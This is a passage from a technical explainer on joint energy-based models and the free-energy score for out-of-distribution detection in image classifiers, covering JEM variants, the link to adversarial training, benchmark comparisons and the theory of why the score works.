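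JEM's images were less impressive. Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that its samples rivaled those of recent generative adversarial networks (GANs), and its inception score of 8.76 does beat that of SNGAN, a GAN. But they pooled samples from several snapshots of the buffer and scored only the tenth with the highest class probabilities. Without that selection the score was about 7.8, and the selected samples scored 7.13 with different scoring software. JEM's FID was much worse than SNGAN's and also worse than that of NCSN, an early relative of today's diffusion models.

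### JEM++ and other sources of samples

When Yang and Ji ran the official JEM code, training regularly diverged before epoch 60 of 150. They noticed that the sampler produced pixels with extreme values when this happened, so they limited how far a single sampling step can move each pixel.

Yang and Ji also started new chains from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training images of one class, instead of from uniform noise. Samples from this distribution look like a blurred average of the class. This change made batch normalization usable. Batch normalization rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of the current batch, which make little sense when the batch mixes photographs with noise. With batch normalization, they could use a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times the highest rate that worked for JEM.

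The speed-up comes from a technique borrowed from adversarial training. Pixel changes interact directly only with the weights of the first layer, so JEM++ computes the gradient through the upper layers once per pass, freezes it, and makes several pixel updates through the first layer alone. With M = 10 passes and five updates per pass, it makes 50 updates with little more computation than 10 would normally take. An epoch took 20.1 minutes instead of 30.1.

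These changes improved stability and accuracy much more than image quality. In the ablation, the version closest to the original JEM diverged at epoch 28 with an accuracy of 88.6%, yet its FID of 35.1 was better than the full method's 37.1. Much of the gain in accuracy came from batch normalization, without which JEM++ reached only 91.1%. A plain classifier with batch normalization is still more accurate than the full JEM++, by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points on CIFAR-100. Yang and Ji also found that accuracy and image quality improved together until about epoch 100, after which each improved at the other's expense.

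VERA, by Grathwohl and others, replaces the Langevin chains with a second network that learns to produce the samples. Its two settings in the table show the same competition, since the one with the better FID is a much worse classifier. A trained sampler can in principle keep up with the energy as it changes during training, which a fixed number of Langevin steps can't, but developers then have to balance two networks.

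Training can also do without samples. In *Score-Based Conditional Generation with Fewer Labeled Data by Self-Calibrating Classifier Guidance*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2023) wanted a classifier that could guide a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Such a classifier has to handle images at every noise level. Their straightforward extension of JEM diverged within 10,000 steps in all ten runs, and a more careful version took about 20 seconds per step.

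They switched to denoising score matching. This method adds Gaussian noise of size σ to an image x, giving x̃, and trains the slope of the free energy so that

−∇F(x̃) ≈ (x − x̃) / σ²

The right-hand side points from the noisy image back to the clean one. Huang and colleagues add this loss to the cross-entropy, and it can also use unlabelled images because it needs no labels. With labels for only 5% of the data, their method generated images of the requested class significantly better than the alternatives they tested. Because the loss fits F, it acts on the common shift, as JEM's term does. But it constrains only the slopes of F, and Dai and Du point out that learned slopes are inaccurate where data are scarce, so the relative depth of two well-separated clusters of images may still be wrong.

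### The link to adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small, often invisible change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training defends against this by attacking each training image and then training on the attacked version with the correct label. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated gradient steps on the pixels and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original.

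Adversarial training resembles JEM's loop because cross-entropy equals E(x,y) − F(x). An attack changes the pixels to increase this loss, which pushes the energy of the correct label up and the free energy down. A Langevin step also changes the pixels to lower the free energy, but adds noise. The weight update then lowers E(x′,y) and raises F(x′) at the attacked image x′, and JEM likewise raises F on its samples. Yang and Ji make the same connection starting from JEM. They drop the noise, treat JEM's training as a game in which the sampler minimizes the energy and the weights respond, and borrow their speed-up from work on PGD.

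PGD stays near a real image, so adversarial training shapes the energy only there. According to *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), attacks raise the joint energy E(x,y) and the training updates lower it again, which flattens the energy around real images. The loss is still cross-entropy, which doesn't change when all the logits for an image shift by the same amount. Adversarial training therefore doesn't make F a log density by construction, any more than ordinary training does.

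Robust classifiers can nevertheless generate recognizable images, by starting from noise and changing the pixels to favor one class. In an ordinary classifier, patterns too faint for people to see are enough to raise a logit, and gradient steps produce those patterns first. Adversarial training makes the network insensitive to them. Raising the logit for "car" substantially then requires larger, visible changes to the pixels, and these tend to resemble parts of cars. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) relies on the same explanation, that attacks on a robust classifier add features resembling the data.

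Grathwohl and colleagues compared three networks by generating images from noise until each network gave "car" a probability above 0.9. The ordinary classifier's images were shapeless noise. The adversarially trained classifier's images had some structure but were unrealistic, while JEM's had visible features of cars.

*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) is one attempt at a general theory, offering a single probabilistic framework for adversarial training and sampling, with or without labels. In 2023, Huang and colleagues still considered it theoretically unclear whether robust classifiers estimate the data distribution accurately. Recognizable pictures don't show that they do, for the same reason that JEM's samples don't.

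JEM is more robust to adversarial attacks than an ordinary classifier, even though it never trains on them. Running a few Langevin steps on an input before classifying it helps further, since these can undo part of the attack. For a fair test, Grathwohl and colleagues gave the attacker access to the gradients of this clean-up procedure, but this took so much computation that they tested only 300 images. At many attack strengths, JEM was still less robust than networks trained against that type of attack.

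### Combining all three, and scaling up

*Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* added adversarial attacks to JEM's training on CIFAR-10 and reported more stable training and better image scores than either JEM or a standard robust classifier. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) notes that JEMs are far less robust than adversarially trained networks, but that the latter lose accuracy on clean images and can't generate well. Its method, EB-JDAT, trains one network on the joint distribution of clean and attacked images and aligns the energies of clean, attacked and generated images. On CIFAR-10 it was more robust than the leading adversarial training methods under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with competitive accuracy on clean images.

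Most of the evidence for joint models comes from images the size of CIFAR-10's, 32 by 32 pixels. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), researchers have developed and tested JEMs almost exclusively on images.

Energy models that only generate have advanced much further. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* (2025) lists an FID of 62.2 for an energy model from JEM's time, 8.4 for a diffusion model and 6.6 for its own best energy model. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (October 2026) showed that an energy model trained by contrast with negative samples can work on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. So neither the energy formulation nor contrastive training rules out good images. These results leave open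 whether the same network can also be a first-rate classifier, given the competition that Yang and Ji observed.

JEM does poorly against dedicated generators such as diffusion models. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) cites JEM's weaker images and the computation that sampling requires as reasons to use a different design, in which a single learned flow both generates and classifies. Others have built classifiers from diffusion models by adding noise to an image, restoring it once for each candidate label and comparing the results. *Joint Flow Matching* notes that this method doesn't guarantee that the classifier and the generator agree, as they do by definition in a JEM.

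### Comparing the mixture with human vision

This consistency makes JEMs useful as a scientific instrument, even where they are not the best tool for either job. Vision scientists have long debated whether human perception works more like a classifier or more like a generative model. Most comparisons pit networks against each other that also differ in architecture, size and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used JEMs to change the objective alone. They trained networks to maximize

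α · c · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y|x)

for eleven values of α from 0 (pure classifier) to 1 (pure density model). This α is a weight, unrelated to the Langevin step size. The factor c rescales the first term so that both have gradients of similar size. Without it, the gradients can differ by orders of magnitude, and α = 0.5 would be nothing like an even mixture.

They then compared the networks with people on six benchmarks.

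| Benchmark | What the comparison measures | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | which distorted image patches look alike | 0.6 |
| Gloss | how shiny rendered surfaces look | 0.5 |
| Label uncertainty | how people's labels for an image are spread over the classes | 0.8 |
| Distorted photographs | whether people and network fail on the same images | 0.5–0.6 |
| Conflicting cues | whether shape or texture decides the label | 0.5–0.6 |
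| Diagnostic regions | which parts of an image matter for recognition | 0.3 |

The best value was never 0 or 1. The gloss result also revises the finding of an earlier study, which reported that a generative network predicted human gloss ratings better than a classifier and cited this as support for generative learning. With the architecture held fixed, the pure classifier beat the pure density model, and an even mixture beat both, as well as the two networks from the earlier study.

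At α = 1 a network never learns which logit belongs to which class, so it is bound to do badly on benchmarks that need a label. Chang Ortega and colleagues leave it out of one analysis of shape and texture for this reason. The informative comparison on those benchmarks is with α = 0. Shape bias, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that a network labels by shape, rose steadily with α, so the optimum of 0.5 to 0.6 in the table apparently reflects accuracy as well as shape bias. The best mixtures reached a shape bias of almost 0.7, against about 0.96 for people. Most of the curves rest on two training runs per value of α. On the distorted photographs, large diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion still matched human errors better than any JEM, though they had far more training data.

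The practical obstacles had hardly changed since 2019. Chang Ortega and colleagues used 20 Langevin steps, a replay buffer and learning rates of at most 10^−4, and left out batch normalization because it often prevented convergence. For ImageNet they trained on the compressed output of a pretrained autoencoder instead of on pixels, and they still budgeted four to five days per run on a current data-center GPU.

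One of their experiments bears on what F contains. They took images with the shape of one object and the texture of another and ran Langevin steps on them before classification, moving each image towards lower free energy. This shifted the answers towards shape for networks with α of 0.3 or more, but made almost no difference for the pure classifier. The sampler can follow the slope of the pure classifier's free energy just as well, but doing so didn't bring out the object's shape.

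## Scoring unfamiliar inputs by free energy

The best-known use of free energy is to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs with an ordinary classifier, trained without JEM's density term. Liu and colleagues proposed the method in 2020. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes F but not the cross-entropy loss, so no theorem guarantees that an unfamiliar input gets a high F. The score still did well on most of the 2020 tests, but results on newer networks are mixed.

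### The detector

The detector computes F(x) = −LSE(x) from the classifier's logits and rejects the input if F exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer can compute F for, say, 1,000 familiar images held out from training, sort the values in ascending order and take the 950th. The detector will then accept about 95% of familiar inputs. Setting the threshold this way requires no OOD examples and doesn't change the classifier's weights or predictions. However, a developer needs OOD data to measure what share of OOD inputs the detector accepts.

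Liu and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by temperatures T of up to 1,000. Detection got worse as T rose, so they kept T at 1 and described the score as parameter-free. A likely reason for the decline is that T·log Σ exp(f_k/T) approaches T·log K plus the average logit as T grows. In a classifier whose logits average close to zero, the score then differs little between inputs.

### Free energy against softmax confidence

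The usual baseline flags an input when its top softmax probability is low. The logarithm of that probability, as noted earlier, is

log max p = max f + F

The log of the softmax confidence is the free energy F computed after subtracting each input's largest logit, max f, from all its logits. It therefore equals max f + F. Liu and colleagues object to this shift because familiar inputs tend to have a high max f and a low F, so the two trends work against each other in the sum. The result depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the rest, not on the overall level of the logits.

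Two inputs to a three-label classifier show how the rankings can differ.

| Input | Logits | Top probability | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4, −10 | 0.881 | −6.13 |
| 2 | 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | −3.02 |

Input 1 is more suspicious by softmax confidence because its second label comes close to the first, while input 2 is more suspicious by free energy because even its best label has a modest logit. Each input's logits average zero, so this disagreement doesn't come from a constant added to all of them. Such a constant could still reverse the free-energy ranking. Adding 4 to every logit of input 2 lowers its F to −7.02, making it the more familiar input by free energy without changing its probabilities.

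In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned almost the same top probability to a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset (0.99). But the images' free energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

The same identity also reveals a weakness of free energy. Rearranged, it reads

−F = max f − log max p

so of two inputs with the same top logit, the one with the less confident prediction has the lower F and counts as more familiar. The effect is negligible for confident predictions but can be large when there are many classes. The top logit on its own, another common score, keeps the magnitude and avoids this side effect.

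### The results of 2020

Liu and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested each on six sets of OOD images, including textures, scenes and house numbers. The table gives the average FPR95, here the percentage of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepted.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 51.04 | 80.41 | 22.52 |
| Free energy | 33.01 | 73.60 | 13.83 |
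| ODIN | 35.71 | 74.64 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.08 | 54.04 | – |
| Outlier Exposure (extra training) | 8.53 | 58.10 | 4.03 |
| Energy fine-tuning (extra training) | 3.32 | 47.55 | 2.45 |

ODIN raises the temperature and slightly perturbs the input before taking the top probability. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's feature vector lies from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary together. It did much better than free energy on CIFAR-100, but its performance was erratic. It wrongly accepted 21% of one set of resized scene photographs and 91% of a set of cropped ones.

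The 18-point drop in the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 became the method's headline result, but the average AUROC over the same six test sets rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. The AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22% on textures and from 91.89% to 90.96% on house numbers, although the false positive rate improved on both. The two ROC curves must therefore cross. Free energy was better at the point where the detector accepts 95% of familiar images and worse over some other part of the curve.

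### Fine-tuning with margins

If a developer has images that are safe to treat as outliers, further training can widen the gap in F. Liu and colleagues add two penalties to the cross-entropy, one for a familiar image x_in and one for an outlier x_out:

λ · [max(0, F(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − F(x_out))²]

The first penalty is zero once the familiar image's F is below the margin m_in, and the second is zero once the outlier's F is above m_out. On CIFAR-10 the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. With these margins, a familiar image with F = −20 contributes 3² = 9 and an outlier with F = −7 contributes 2² = 4, before both are multiplied by λ = 0.1. The squared hinge is flat once an image is on the right side of its margin, so F doesn't diverge. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies, but found that the energies then did not stabilize.

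Unlike cross-entropy, these penalties act directly on the common shift. The gradient of the first penalty on logit k is −2λ(F − m_in)·p_k, which sums to −2λ(F − m_in) over the classes. In principle, a network could satisfy both margins by shifting all logits up for familiar images and down for outliers, without changing any prediction. Such shifts can't satisfy Outlier Exposure, the older method in the table, because it trains the network to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes.

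Liu and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. Fine-tuning took ten passes over the training data, about six minutes on one GPU, and changed the test error by at most about half a percentage point. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, it reduced the share of house numbers accepted from 86% to 29%, but the share of resized scenes accepted fell only from 79% to 65%. The Mahalanobis score accepted 21% of the resized scenes without using any outliers. All the fine-tuned results come from a single training run.

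*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* warns against training on OOD data in general, because the possible outliers are endless and a detector trained on some of them may miss others. In an example from *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a classifier of handwritten Japanese characters had to detect handwritten digits, and free energy alone gave an AUROC of 89.6. Fine-tuning with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers raised it to 91.4, while fine-tuning with handwritten Latin characters raised it to 99.8. Fine-tuning helps more when the outliers resemble the OOD inputs the detector will receive, but a developer often can't know those inputs in advance.

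### The missing normalizer

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also objects to the margin loss on theoretical grounds. Ignoring log Z is safe for a fixed network, but log Z changes as fine-tuning changes the weights. Since −log p(x) = F(x) + log Z, lowering F on familiar images doesn't necessarily raise their probability. The paper tracked a stand-in for Z, summed over the benchmark's images, and found that it fluctuated strongly during fine-tuning.

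Its remedy is a loss on differences in free energy, in which log Z cancels:

−log σ([F(x_per) − F(x_in)] / β)

Here σ is the logistic function and β is 10. The printed formula omits the minus sign, but without it training would push the energies in the wrong direction. x_per is a familiar image altered by a transformation such as rotation, blurring, cutting out a patch or shuffling the pieces, so the method doesn't require a collection of outliers.

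| Average AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy, no tuning | 90.00 | 80.15 |
| Transformed images, margin loss | 96.22 | 83.32 |
| Transformed images, difference loss | 96.30 | 88.03 |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the transformed images, whichever loss is used. On CIFAR-100 the difference loss does clearly better, but the two runs also used different learning rates and different weights for the energy term, so the loss may not explain the whole gap. In one comparison, where the CIFAR-100 classifier had to detect CIFAR-10 images, tuning lowered the AUROC from 79.05 to 75.22. The paper suggests that some transformed images overlap with CIFAR-10. With the larger ResNet-50, however, the method raised the AUROC on this pair from 82.27 to 94.56.

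The objection is correct about likelihood, but Liu and colleagues designed the margin loss to create a gap in energy, which is all a detector uses. The new loss doesn't maximize likelihood either. For a sufficiently flexible network, it is minimized when −F/β equals log p_in(x) − log p_per(x) plus a constant, where p_in and p_per are the densities of original and transformed images. F then measures how much more common an image is among the originals than among the transformed copies. To get the likelihood gradient, the comparison images would have to come from the model's own density, as JEM's samples are meant to.

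### JEM as a detector

JEM's density ranks inputs by F alone, so JEM is the natural test of whether training for likelihood makes a better detector. Liu and colleagues compared it with their own scores on CIFAR-10 classifiers. In the table below, Glow is a generative model with a computable density, and CelebA is a set of photographs of faces.

| AUROC on a 0–1 scale | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
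|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, one density per class | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, top probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, free energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The ordinary classifier's free energy beat JEM's, by 24 points on house numbers, even though JEM was trained to make its free energy represent a density. JEM's softmax confidence also beat its density on all three sets. The short sampling chains described earlier may have made JEM's density less accurate, but Glow needs no such sampler and did no better. These results make it doubtful that free energy works as a score because it measures density.

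### Clipping, pruning and hidden layers

Most successors keep the formula for F but change the logits that go into it. The logits are weighted sums of the features in the last hidden layer, so a few unusually large features can lower F on an unfamiliar input. ReAct, as *MM++* (2026) describes it, caps these features at a fixed value and computes the energy from the resulting logits. DICE drops some of the last layer's weights, according to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026). ASH sets many late activations to zero, and SCALE multiplies the activations by a factor without removing any.

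Other methods adapt F. *MahaVar* (2026) mentions one that weights the energy by an input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training data. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists versions for graph networks and for images with several labels, where the detector adds up one energy per label. It also lists a score that uses the size of the energy's gradient instead of its value.

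*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies the log-sum-exp to the activations of earlier layers. No softmax follows those layers, so the result is a soft maximum of the activations rather than a free energy in the sense of the identity above. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the best hidden layer raised the AUROC from 91.21 to 96.00 on clearly different images. But an oracle with access to the right answers picked both that layer and the sign of the score, because in some layers the OOD images had the lower energy. Three methods that combined all the layers without an oracle scored between 86.24 and 88.98, below the plain logits.

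The same paper applied the margin loss to every hidden convolutional layer, with ImageNet photographs as outliers. The AUROC on clearly different images rose from 84.86 to 98.48 for CIFAR-10 and from 67.86 to 94.06 for CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy fell by more than four points in both cases, much more than when Liu and colleagues tuned the logits alone.

### Current standings

The standard benchmark is OpenOOD, which *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended to larger datasets. It distinguishes near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD images, which don't. The first two columns below come from *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and are averages over six OOD datasets. The others come from *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), which tested four ImageNet classifiers in October 2026 and gave near-OOD and far-OOD images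 equal weight. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers. All values are AUROC in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, RegNet | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 89.83 | 78.60 | 80.63 | 87.13 | 79.78 | 81.53 |
| Top logit | 89.90 | 80.14 | 83.02 | 91.86 | 75.92 | 80.23 |
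| Free energy | 90.00 | 80.15 | 82.68 | 92.09 | 70.70 | 77.27 |
| GEN | 90.30 | 80.23 | 83.31 | 92.83 | 83.82 | 84.97 |
| KNN | 92.19 | 81.66 | 80.64 | 90.33 | 82.46 | 80.49 |
| ViM | – | – | 82.38 | 90.24 | 84.93 | 84.22 |
| ReAct | – | 80.52 | 85.52 | 83.62 | 77.48 | 81.93 |
| SCALE | – | – | 88.94 | 91.08 | 66.97 | 70.66 |

Free energy beats the top probability by 2 and 5 points on the two convolutional ImageNet networks, but trails it by 9 and 4 points on the two transformers. On the small CIFAR networks, free energy is practically tied with the top logit, as expected with confident predictions over few classes. On the transformers, it trails the top logit by 5 and 3 points. Free energy and the top logit differ only by the term −log max p, so that term must cause the gap by making inputs with unconfident predictions look familiar.

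GEN beats free energy in every column, by up to 13 points. It computes a generalized entropy from the softmax probabilities alone, so it can't use the common shift or anything else the softmax discards. This weakens the argument that softmax confidence fails because it discards magnitude. The top probability ignores useful information, but much of it seems to be in the other probabilities.

The false positive rates also favor the top probability. On CIFAR-10, its rate is 37.21% and free energy's is 48.24%, the opposite of the ranking that Liu and colleagues reported. The networks differ, and the definition of the rate probably does too. Gursoy and Mansard explain that OpenOOD measures the share of familiar images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. That is the other end of the ROC curve, where the 2020 results had not ruled out the top probability doing better. Free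 energy may suit an application that must rarely reject familiar inputs, but be a poor choice for one that must catch nearly every unfamiliar input.

Feature-distance methods do better than free energy on average, though not in every case. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes ViM as combining a logit score with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. CADRef, which compares an input's features with those typical of its class, has the highest average over the four ImageNet networks, at 87.12. GEN averages 86.23, ViM 85.44, KNN 83.48 and free energy 80.69.

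*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the general argument for these methods: scores based only on logits ignore the statistics of the training features, which can make them less reliable. However, CADRef, ViM and KNN all need access to the training features at setup, and on ImageNet KNN has to store and search 1.28 million vectors. Distances can also be misleading because, as *CORE* (2026) notes, a few training points in high dimensions can become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, making OOD inputs look close to familiar ones.

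*CORE* also calls logit-based scores the most consistent family across architectures in its own benchmarks. That fits the top probability, whose AUROC varies by 7 points over the four ImageNet networks, but not free energy, whose AUROC varies by 21. Nor does it fit SCALE, which is the best method on ResNet-50 but worse than plain free energy on both transformers. The activation methods can do barely better than chance on some networks. ASH's AUROC falls to 52.38 on ViT, and DICE's falls to 54.46 on Swin.

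Gursoy and Mansard then replaced the OOD images with ImageNet images altered slightly to fool the classifier. Free energy averaged 70.29 over ten kinds of attack on RegNet, but only 55 to 60 on the other three networks. Their own detector combines three signals, including a free energy computed after subtracting each class's average logit. It scored highest on all four networks, but only 62 to 72. These attacks didn't target the detectors, and an attacker who optimized against the new detector could evade it.

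### A test on apple leaves

Benchmarks such as CIFAR and ImageNet cover many kinds of objects, but *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that detectors get worse when the training images all come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans or satellite pictures. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested such a case with a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The OOD images were cars, textures and flowers.

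| AUROC on a 0–1 scale | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Leaf accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.934 |
| Free energy | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 0.934 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.936 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.923 |

Shah describes the step from top probability to free energy as a meaningful improvement, but the numbers don't bear this out. Free energy gains 0.034 on cars, gains almost nothing on textures and loses 0.011 on flowers. On cars both scores are close to guessing, and on flowers both are worse than guessing, so the classifier is on the whole surer of its answer for a flower than for an apple leaf. (Shah's text elsewhere gives 0.58 for the top probability on flowers, which is what 0.415 becomes if the sign of the score is reversed.)

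The network's features contained a usable signal even before fine-tuning, since the distance to the five nearest training images in feature space separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class also helped a great deal, without using any outliers.

Energy fine-tuning gave the best results on all three test sets. It used only 1,600 outlier photographs, from a collection of images that tend to mislead ImageNet classifiers, and no images from the test sets. Shah set the margins at the median energies that the original classifier gave to held-out leaves and outliers, instead of copying the values from 2020. The tuned network gave one leaf a free energy of −9.4 and one flower a free energy of −1.4. The tuning had also changed the features, since the nearest-neighbour distance now reached an AUROC of 0.98 on flowers. The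 method failed when the learning rate was too high, because the energy term dominated the loss before the network had learned the classes.

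## Why the free-energy score works when it does

Free energy separates familiar from unfamiliar images well on some networks and poorly on others. Its successes have two main explanations. The density explanation is that −F approximates log p(x), so the detector rejects improbable inputs. The feature-strength explanation is that F reflects how strongly an input activates the network's learned features, so the detector rejects inputs that lack familiar features. The explanations differ on inputs with unusually strong features, which can be improbable and still have a low F.

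### The argument from cross-entropy

Liu and colleagues call energy scores "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". They argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of the correct label, and that F closely approximates this energy because the correct label dominates the sum inside the LSE. They conclude that training also lowers F on the training data.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the loss. The loss for one example is E(x,y) − F(x), which is exactly the error of that approximation. Training shrinks the gap between E(x,y) and F(x), but the gap can be small at any level of F. A small gradient step of size η on the logits changes F by

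η · (Σ p_k² − p_y)

so F falls only if the correct label's probability exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities. For the logits 5, 1 and 0, F falls by 0.023η if A is the correct label and rises by 0.946η if C is.

Over a whole training run, F usually falls on the training data if the logits average zero, because confident predictions then have a low F. But a detector works only if F is lower on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. Unlike JEM's loss, cross-entropy has no term that raises F on other images, so a network could become confident about every input and lower F everywhere.

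### When the density reading is exact

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give conditions under which −F equals the log density up to a constant. Suppose that all classes are equally common, that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and that the logits are

f_k(x) = −½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

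Then exp f_k(x) is proportional to the density of class k, with the same constant for every class, and its sum over classes is proportional to p(x).

An ordinary last layer computes linear logits, however. Expanding the square gives every class the same term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which the softmax cancels. Dropping it leaves linear logits with exactly the same class probabilities, but their free energy satisfies

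−F(x) = log p(x) + ½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

The extra term grows with the squared distance from the origin. For two classes on a line, with means 2 and −2 and variance 1, the quadratic logits are −½(x − 2)² and −½(x + 2)², and the linear logits are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2.

| x | log p(x) | F, quadratic logits | F, linear logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.92 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.500 |
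| 2 | −1.61 | 0.00 | −2.00 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | −33.61 | 32.00 | −18.00 | 1.000 |

The point x = 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The free-energy score ranks it as by far the least familiar of the three points when the logits are quadratic but as the most familiar when they are linear, even though both classifiers are optimal and make the same predictions.

Images don't follow Gaussian distributions, so Morteza and Li apply the assumption to the features in the last hidden layer. Their score, GEM, fits a Gaussian to each class's features and computes the free energy from the quadratic logits, which gives a density over features instead of images. On the test sets of 2020, GEM wrongly accepted 57% of the OOD images for CIFAR-100, against 74% for ordinary free energy. For CIFAR-10, GEM did worse, accepting 37% against 33%, although it had the better AUROC for both datasets.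 GEM's results were almost identical to those of the Mahalanobis distance, probably because the nearest Gaussian dominates the sum.

*ConjNorm* (Peng, Luo et al., 2024) gives a more general condition. If exp f_k is the unnormalized density of class k and all classes are equally common, then −F matches the log density only if the integral of exp f_k over the feature space is the same for every class. The paper notes that this may not hold in practice. With linear logits and unbounded features, the integral is infinite. The paper also shows that GEM's score departs from the true density when one class has Gamma-distributed features. Its own method searches for a family of distributions that suits the dataset, and it improved on the previous best FPR95 by up to 28% on ImageNet. Density models of features can therefore make good detectors, but this result is not evidence that the ordinary F is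 such a model.

### Missing familiar features

A Gaussian density penalizes long feature vectors, whereas F computed from linear logits generally rewards them. To see why, suppose the last layer has no biases and its class weight vectors average zero. Making a feature vector r times as long multiplies every logit by r. The slope of the LSE in r is Σ p_k f_k / r, which is positive unless all the logits are equal, because the softmax gives more weight to the larger logits and their plain average is zero. Longer features thus always mean a lower F. For the logits 3, −1 and −2:

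| Feature length | Logits | Top probability | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 1.5, −0.5, −1 | 0.821 | −1.70 |
| original | 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | −3.02 |
| double | 6, −2, −4 | 0.9996 | −6.00 |

The top probability also rises with length, so both scores give the same ranking to inputs whose features differ only in length. The scores can disagree when the features also differ in direction.

A detector that treats long feature vectors as a sign of familiarity works if unfamiliar inputs have short ones, and several research groups have found that they do. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) collect this evidence in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* and propose that the network learns features that help to identify the known classes. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features' activations. A new kind of object activates fewer of them, so even its highest logit stays low. On this view, the detector responds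 to the absence of familiar features and cannot detect new ones.

They trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with an activation above 1. Images of the known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of the other four classes had about six. A second experiment used photographs of eight known and seven new kinds of object. They blurred the known objects to find which features respond to the object and not to its background. In the new-class image with the lowest top logit, the features contributed 7.5 less to that logit than they do in a typical known-class image, and object features with positive weights accounted for 6.2 of the difference. Across all 857 new-class images, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

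The hypothesis also implies that an image should look new when its familiar object is hidden. Blurring the objects in the familiar images lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. If the hypothesis is right, training on more classes should also help, because the network then learns richer features. For ten CIFAR-100 classes, adding 80 others to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the logits of the original ten.

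A third prediction, that the top logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, held in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments (0.88 against 0.60 on CIFAR-10) but doesn't hold generally. In the 2020 tests, the Mahalanobis distance did much better than free energy on CIFAR-100. The OOD images in those tests came from other datasets, whereas Dietterich and Guyer held out classes from the same dataset.

Their score was the top logit, but the results probably also hold for F, which is close to the negated top logit when predictions are confident. DICE, the pruned version of the free-energy score, performed within 0.05 of the top logit on all five of their benchmarks. They also report that the class weights for each feature sum to almost exactly zero, so feature strength affects F by making the predicted probabilities more uneven, not by shifting all the logits equally.

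The mechanism may also help explain why free energy did so badly on the ViT in the ImageNet comparison. Vision transformers of this type normalize the final features before the last layer, which removes much of the variation in the features' length.

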